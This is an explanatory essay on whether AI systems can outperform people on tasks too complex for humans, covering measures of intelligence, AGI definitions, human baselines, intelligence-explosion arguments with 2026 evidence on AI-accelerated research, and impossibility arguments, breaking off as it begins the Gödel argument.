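# Whether AI can outperform humans on tasks too complicated for people, and whether that makes it an evolutionary competitor

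## What it means to be smarter than people or better at a task

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work for which people need to think, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Machines have long outperformed people at some of this work, such as arithmetic. As machines have overtaken people at more tasks, researchers have taken up two larger questions. The first is whether AI systems can be smarter than people overall, even at tasks too complicated for any person. The second is whether such systems would compete with humanity as one species competes with another. That depends on whether they change by natural selection, the process in which inherited differences affect how many descendants each member of a population leaves. The two questions are separate, because bacteria evolve without being intelligent, and a machine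 could in principle outperform everyone at every task while people decided which copies of it existed.

A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training automatically adjusts those numbers over many examples or trials until the outputs improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that runs in a loop so it can take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one.

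"The AI beat the experts" can mean several different things. It may mean that the system once produced a better answer than the experts did. Reliable performance is a stronger claim, that the system would do so again on most attempts and on new problems of the same kind. General ability means doing well across many kinds of task, including ones the developers did not prepare for. Researchers call a machine whose general ability is comparable to a person's an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Intelligence is harder to define than any of these, because researchers disagree about whether it is the same thing as general ability or whatever produces that ability.

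Whether an AI system outperforms people can depend on whether its average or its best result is counted. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how developers should report test results. Their sample text describes an imaginary model that averages 47.3% on a test and reaches 68.8% on its best run. Their imaginary experts average 62%, which is above the model's average but below its best. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn that a real system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, particularly if the task has many steps.

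How much an AI's reliability matters depends on the task. When answers are easy to check accurately, a single success may be enough, since a proof found on the thousandth attempt is still correct. Reliability matters much more on open-ended tasks, such as running a project, because there is no easy test to pick out the good run from the bad ones.

### Two ways to measure intelligence

The best-known attempt to turn intelligence into a single number, for people, animals and machines alike, comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from a sentence that they distil from older definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, a person as much as a program. It takes turns with an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.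 In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this mould with a little imagination, and the measure adds up how well the agent does in all of them:

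Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent and μ for one environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth. The Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every such environment that a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

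Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally, and Occam's razor says to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify a measure of intelligence. One worry is that the tasks people care about may not have short descriptions. Running a hospital would take an enormous program to describe, so it would get almost no weight.

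Nobody can compute Υ, because doing so requires K(μ). To establish K(μ), one would have to check whether any program shorter than the best one found so far does the same job. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. So there is generally no way to be sure that the best program found is the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this and suggest approximating the sum with a random sample of environments. Program length also depends on the machine that runs the program, so changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

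The formula allows some comparisons even without exact values. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A toy program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter do not know how people would score, but they raise the possibility that people do no better than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. A machine might therefore count as smarter than a person on this scale and still be useless at most of what people do.

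*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects to an absolute scale of intelligence and argues that researchers should compare machines with people on the kinds of task that people face. More fundamentally, it disputes that skill at a task shows intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because they had to use general abilities to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its builders can give it almost any level of skill by writing in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it did not know in advance, after allowing for its built-in knowledge, the amount of its practice and how far the new situations differ from the practised ones.

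The two measures can rank the same systems differently. Suppose the world contains only four games. Systems A and B begin with the same built-in knowledge, but A's developers give it a million practice rounds of each of games 1 to 3, while B's developers give it a hundred of each. Neither system encounters game 4 before the test.

| Game | Complexity (K) | Weight | Reward to A | Reward to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
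| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Legg and Hutter's formula ranks A higher. Chollet would rank B higher, because it reached most of A's skill with one ten-thousandth of the practice and did three times as well in the game that was new to both. The example somewhat overstates A's score on the formula, since the real sum covers every game that a computer could run, and a system with practice at only three would do about as badly as Deep Blue. The two rankings differ only if A has practiced a good part of the simple games, which may roughly describe a model whose training data include a large share of everything people have written.

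Legg and Hutter's formula does favor fast learning, since an agent that learns a game quickly collects more reward from it, but it leaves out everything that happened before the test began. Whether that omission is a fault depends on what one wants to know. The amount of practice a system needed matters to an employer who wants to move it to a new kind of work, but not to a chess player who is about to lose to one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position, treating efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubting that it is the whole of it.

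Chollet built a benchmark on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles ask the solver to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Scores alone can hide large differences in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems of similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may only measure a knack for one class of puzzle. It also notes that a system can exceed an educated adult on questions that need knowledge and stay near the bottom on ARC, in which case it would meet one definition of general intelligence but not another.

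### Definitions of general AI

Most definitions of AGI avoid the word "intelligence" and instead name a group of people for the machine to match. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential scheme from Google DeepMind, graded systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform: 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and 100% for "superhuman". It also separated narrow systems from general ones. It rated the chess program Stockfish as a superhuman narrow system. It rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging", the lowest general level, meaning about as capable as an unskilled person, and it placed no system at the higher general levels. Those ratings are now out of date, but people still judge AI systems by what share of people they outperform and on how many tasks.

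*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. These totals are out of date. GPT-5's individual scores are more interesting because they were so uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Strong abilities can offset a missing one in an average, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that requires adequacy in every domain for general intelligence.

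The most recent of these schemes, by Burnell and colleagues, lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each one, it would report the percentage of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. The scheme gives no overall score, so a system's profile can be very uneven, and it makes no assumption about whether abilities rise together in machines as they tend to in people.

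All three bars are well below the best human performance for most of their range. A system could match a well-educated adult in every one of the ten abilities and still do worse than any decent lawyer on a legal question. From here on, superhuman performance means doing a stated task better than the best people at it. When a system has beaten some weaker group, writers should say which group.

### Four kinds of complicated task

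Legg and Hutter consider a task hard when even the simplest good solution to it is complex. A complicated task can therefore be easy. They imagine an environment with many intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing works as well as anything else. Tasks tend to be hard for people in one of four ways.

A task can be too complicated for people because it has too many options to search. A chess player who considers 30 moves at each of ten turns faces about 590 trillion lines of play and has to ignore nearly all of them, so sometimes misses the best one. Other tasks involve too many interacting parts to predict, as with the weather or a living cell. A thousand parts make 499,500 pairs, and someone can understand every part separately without being able to predict what the whole will do next. Some tasks have too many steps to carry out without error.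 A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-step job without a mistake, and at 99.9% the chance is still only about 61%. Others require too much reading. Someone who reads one paper an hour gets through about 2,000 in a full working year.

A computer's speed and memory help directly with searching and reading. They help less with long chains of steps, where a small error rate ruins a machine's work just as it ruins a person's. On tasks with interacting parts, the problem may be missing measurements, which speed can't supply. So outperforming people on one kind of complicated task is rather weak evidence that a machine will do so on others. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about language in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* They note that machines outdo people fairly easily at arithmetic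 and memory, while most language tasks also require knowledge and inference.

### What makes a comparison fair

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task, with their tools and time limits given. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined how AI researchers measure people and concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons. McCaslin and colleagues drew on that work for their reporting rules. Under these rules, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, how long they had, which tools they could use, their incentives to do well, and any differences between their test and the machine's. Any of these details can change the result of a comparison with doctors or forecasters.

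Declerck and colleagues describe comparisons made without such rules. By 2023 the leading systems had passed the human baseline on 6 of the 10 tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, and people had begun to call their language ability superhuman. On almost every task, though, the humans had answered only a small sample of the questions that the machines answered, in one case 3% of them. Participants on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and researchers often didn't report who the participants were. *ChatBench* (2025) suggests that low pay is probably not the worst of these faults. Participants in a pilot that rewarded correct answers did better than those in an earlier pilot in 19 of 27 comparisons, but only slightly.

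The answer key can also be wrong. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding. They agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time, and only 45% of the time when judging whether a remark was supportive, which is worse than flipping a coin. A machine that scored 90% on those judgments would match the key better than people do, but that wouldn't show that it understood support better.

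Leakage is a problem specific to testing machines. Developers train models on much of the public internet, and if a benchmark's questions and answers are there, a high score may reflect recall. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test questions and an outside auditor. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, though they acknowledge that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A comparison with people should at least give them the same tools.

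Better human baselines are possible, but they take time and money. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing research experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Experts and AI systems then had the same computing budget, time and AI coding assistant, and the baseline was the best human attempt at each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used an easier baseline for its six research-engineering tasks, the mean score of people who had spent about eight hours on them. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Because "human" performance increasingly includes some machine help, researchers need to report how much of it a baseline includes.

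Whether an AI system counts as better than people can depend on whether it is compared with the average person or the best one. In an invented test, 40 practising engineers check 100 bridge plans, each with one hidden design error. They get eight hours, their usual software and a bonus for every error they find. On average they find 62 errors. The best engineer finds 88, and a team of five who pool their findings gets 93. An AI system with the same software and time averages 78 over ten runs, which beats 36 of the 40 engineers. It has clearly outperformed the average professional, and Morris and colleagues would call it "expert" at this task. It has not shown superhuman performance, because the best engineer and the team both found more errors.

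Even if the system's best run found 90 errors, that single result would not change the conclusion. But if an engineer can confirm each reported error in a minute, it is fair to run the system ten times, pool the findings, and compare them with the team's.

Human scores can be much higher when a puzzle counts as solved if anyone in a group solves it. On the original version of Chollet's ARC benchmark, online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, but for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten assigned workers found the solution, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post about the benchmark's harder successor. A system that scored 80% would do much better than the average worker but much worse than the ten workers combined.

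The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to place groups of people on a single scale of ability, using scores from technical and scientific benchmarks. It puts average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts in the relevant field at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. Most groups have only two to four scores, so the exact spacing means little. When the lab added benchmarks of common sense, average people ranked above the experts, because they had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for machines, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

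## The case that machines can surpass people in general

Machines already outperform the best people at some specific tasks. The argument that they could surpass people at every kind of intellectual work goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

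Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity must also beat them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't show that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, or that the improvements would continue after that. Most of Good's paper is about how the first machine might work. Good says little beyond "unquestionably" about whether the improvements would continue.

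### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), setting out each assumption separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
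2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also makes each of his claims conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a war or a decision not to build the machine. A successful ban on AI would therefore not refute the argument.

Chalmers argues that AI is possible because the brain is itself a machine, so engineers could in principle copy its workings in a computer. He adds that evolution, an unguided process, produced human intelligence, so engineers with some understanding of what they are doing should be able to produce it too. Philosophers who hold that no computer could reproduce what a brain does reject this part of his argument.

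The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving the method produces more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Copying a brain may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can add data and computing power or find a better training procedure.

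The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the machines are almost 11 times as capable as the first after 25 generations and about 117 times as capable after 50. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, so that the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines level off about 21% above the first. Both cases fit Good's definition, which provides only that each machine designs a successor better than itself.

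So someone can accept that machines will surpass every human and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. AI+ is enough for the narrower claim that machines can surpass people in general.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several things that "more intelligent than people" can mean. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a copy of a human mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The rest of the world would not speed up, so a one-week laboratory experiment would feel to it like a wait of 192 years.

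A collective superintelligence gets its power from numbers and organization, as a large company or a scientific field does. It works well on problems that people can split into parts, but less well on those that need one very good idea or one consistent plan. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players.

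Bostrom's remaining form is quality superintelligence, a mind that thinks at least as fast as a person and much better. The usual comparison is with other animals. Neither a chimpanzee with a thousand years nor a million chimpanzees would work out calculus. This form is the hardest to describe because nobody has met an example. It is also the most disputed, whereas computers clearly have the advantage in speed and numbers. Bostrom replies that the distinction may matter less in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually do the research needed to build the others.

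In a 2023 lecture called *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gives a separate reason to expect machines to surpass people. He argues that copies of a digital model can share what they learn. Developers put identical copies of a model on many computers and give each copy different text. Each copy calculates how to change its adjustable numbers to predict its own text better. The computers average these changes and apply the average to every copy, so each copy also learns from the text given to the others.

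People can't share what they learn by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and the strengths in one would be useless in another. They have to talk instead. Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, can exchange 16 trillion bits in one update. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey that many. Many of the model's bits are redundant, so this comparison overstates the machines' advantage, but a large correction would still leave a large gap.

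The advantage of pooling what copies learn has limits. It applies during training, and most models don't change their adjustable numbers while people use them, so what one copy works out in use reaches the others only if developers train on it later. Copies that share everything they learn also share their mistakes. Pooling compensates for slow learning, but each copy still needs as many examples to learn from. People learn many things from far fewer examples, so Chollet's measure of intelligence would score a system lower if it needed the pooled reading of a thousand copies.

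### Why stop at the human level?

People who hold this view think the human level of ability is an accident of biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. Natural selection did not favor skill at number theory. The methods developers use to improve AI have no built-in limit at the human level, and chess programs improved from beginner to world champion level and then kept improving.

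People who make this case often compare brains with computer hardware. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at no more than about 120 meters a second, and light in an optical cable is more than a million times faster. These ratios don't make a computer millions of times more intelligent, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections working at once. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. A single leading AI chip reached about 10^15 in 2022, but that speed alone didn't give it human-level intelligence.

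The hardware figures show that physics allows computers much more powerful than the brain, but they can't show whether anyone has found the right program to run or how much training it would need.

### Who holds the view in late 2026

Some heads of AI companies now say that AI is beginning to surpass people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on November 2 that AI had mostly been less smart than the smartest scientists at the start of the year and "now it's mostly smarter than them". He also said that AI could do many parts of white-collar jobs, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026). "Mostly" could mean smarter in most respects or smarter than most of those scientists. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* notes that Altman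 offered no concrete evidence for either claim.

Company heads have a commercial interest in such statements. At the Abu Dhabi event, OpenAI announced partnerships with the state oil company and with G42, an Emirati technology group. A month later Altman said the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe". TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) describes the occasion, an Amazon conference at which the two companies announced a larger partnership. But salesmanship is probably not the whole explanation, because Altman has also called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people, which could cost OpenAI money if anyone adopted them. The company also says it paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*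 (2026).

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post of November 22 that the remaining gaps before models greatly surpass people in every field "are no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Wang's evidence is that a mathematician at Anthropic had just proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Wang argues that AI research takes much less intellect than that, so models will be smart enough to automate it and will be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves".

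Wang's argument assumes that mathematics and AI research can be placed on one scale of intellectual difficulty. A computer can check a proof line by line, whereas an idea for training a model may take weeks of computing to test. The know-how, infrastructure work and experimentation that Wang treats as details could also be most of an AI researcher's job.

Forecasts with dates are easier to check. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, which is well short of surpassing the best people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years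 and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In a debate that Patel published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil disagrees about the speed but also expects machines to take over the work eventually. Even 2040 would be early by the standard of Chalmers's argument, which allowed centuries.

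### Do better models build better models?

The early dates depend heavily on something like the proportionality thesis. As AI systems get better at many tasks, they must also get better at designing their successors, by enough to keep progress accelerating. Chalmers had no way to measure this in 2010, but OpenAI published relevant figures in November 2026.

Before developers teach a language model to chat or to reason at length, they pretrain it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln(p) across tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 0.99, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and at 0.76, about 47%.

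*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and expects more transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

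Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, put the reasoning more simply in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Barak's reasoning is that a smaller number means a better model, clever ideas make the number smaller, and better models are better at producing clever ideas. This is Good's argument with a measurable quantity in place of intelligence.

Pretraining loss has been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and under six months at the new one.

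An explosion would look like this in its early stages, but so would several less dramatic things. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The user doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found. It fits the timing well, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish it from self-improvement.

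Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in intelligence. GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than GPT-4's, as Mowshowitz notes, yet GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of that gain came after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn more reward. Kaplan (2026), who gives Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Broader indexes of ability show no matching break in OpenAI's trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well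 they use additional output tokens.

Another METR study looked for the feedback more directly, inside Anthropic, using eleven weeks of interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and estimated that AI might account for 80% of the acceleration, though it called that figure uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range for the speedup was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. That analysis would help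 readers judge whether the gains will shrink.

The 80% is also open to challenge. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks similar, so it may be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning. A single speedup at each company is weaker evidence for an explosion than two at the same company would be.

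Measurements of research work show that AI helps a great deal but people are still necessary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such internal data that the length of task AI can handle at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts of imminent superintelligence require.

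METR has also tried to measure diminishing returns. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Agents generally do better below that budget and people above it. The first test used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. People spent roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two of six models gained about 1% and 1.5% with up to $10,000 a run. People would have gained about 4% with the same money.

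That test dates from July, before GPT-6, and people may already have worked on the contest problem unusually thoroughly. But it does test whether further spending on agents keeps producing improvements, which is the relevant question. METR (2026) expects that at some point the returns to spending on agents will no longer diminish faster than the returns to spending on people. The expenditure horizon would then disappear, and if that happened across all the leading companies' AI research, the research would count as automated by many definitions. Even then, Good's explosion could happen only if the gains from one generation to the next did not shrink too quickly.

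## The case that machines cannot surpass people, or that the question is badly put

People who doubt the case for superhuman machines tend to make one of three claims, and each needs a different answer. Some hold that no machine could ever match human intelligence. Others hold that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "smarter than people" has no clear meaning. A third group accepts that machines may surpass people and doubts only that this will transform the world quickly. For example, a new AI proof of an old conjecture is evidence about what machines can do, but almost no evidence about how fast a hospital will reorganize.

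### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that an AI as intelligent as a person is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They compare such an AI to a perpetual motion machine, and they think engineers can't even match the general intelligence of a crow. In the book's first edition, Landgrebe and Smith summarize the argument roughly like this:

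1. To build an AGI, engineers need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to get it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore, an AGI is impossible.

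Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. They call a language model a "logic system" because its behavior, though complicated, follows from equations. They also consider a nuclear reactor a logic system until it gets out of control, when it becomes a complex one. In a reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) list seven properties that make a system complex, and they find all seven in human intelligence. One is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity being forecast in about 20 days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days.

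Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this shows at most a practical difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean mathematical impossibility, as in Turing's result about programs that run forever. But Turing proved his result, while for complex systems Landgrebe and Smith rely on the failure of the methods mathematicians have tried and on the judgment of physicists such as Richard Feynman. Rapaport notes how often they write of "existing" or "known" mathematics, which leaves room for new kinds. They answer that human mathematical ability can describe only regularities, probably for biological reasons. That seems to weaken their claim, because a machine might not share a limit that comes from human biology.

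The premise about emulating the brain looks weaker still. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, producing a result in the same way as a person, from simulation, producing it in any way at all. Most AI researchers want only simulation. Rapaport also doubts that machines need the near-perfect reliability that Landgrebe and Smith ask of them. A self-driving car needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, whose safety isn't mathematically proven.

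Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection, since nobody knows how to emulate even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. They concede that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, is "certainly more capable" at Go than people. They deny that it is more intelligent, because to them intelligence means responding well to a new kind of situation, suddenly and without trial and error. But if a machine can be more capable than people without being more intelligent, their argument doesn't rule out machines that do most work better than the best people.

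In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) grants that nobody can accurately model some complex systems but rejects the conclusion. People can't predict such systems accurately either, as storms and market crashes show. If people get by on rough guesses, a computer might too. Landgrebe and Smith disown the version of their argument that Simon attacks here, though they agree that it has a flaw. Simon also distinguishes copying one particular brain from building something of the same type. A weather simulation can produce realistic weather without being able to predict whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year.

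Some of Landgrebe and Smith's claims can be tested. They wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT could respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not in any training material, so this looks wrong as a general limit. The weather is a complex system, and AI forecasts of it show that useful prediction doesn't require an exact model. It is harder to dismiss their claims that no machine will be able to look after young children in a playground or give a heckler a witty reply. A robot that looked after children well in playgrounds it had never seen before would be strong evidence against them.

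The second edition extends the argument to language models and adds a chapter on the limits of physics, but its publisher says the core argument "remains the same". Both men were still defending the book in an interview that Kinsella (2025) shared that December in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*.

The new edition also pays more attention to practical skill, or knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* summarizes a separate argument about practical skill by the computer scientist Peter Denning. A virtuoso violinist can't tell a beginner how to play beautifully, and Denning argues that people can't put into a machine what they can't put into words. His example is Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common sense as facts a computer could use. After 40 years it had 25 million entries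 and still couldn't turn software into an expert.

Cyc is good evidence against trying to write down everything people know, but machine learning doesn't require that. Go players often can't explain why a move looks right, and AlphaGo learned to find such moves from examples and practice. Denning's argument may be stronger for physical skills, since nobody has a collection of examples of them comparable to the written record. Denning also says that a robot can't know how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but an audience could still prefer the robot.

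### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument for impossibility rests on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and makes no claims about biology. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can list the theorems one after another. The system is consistent if its theorems never include both a statement and its negation.

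1. Suppose that a computer program captures everything a certain mathematician can prove about whole numbers. Its output forms a formal system, F.
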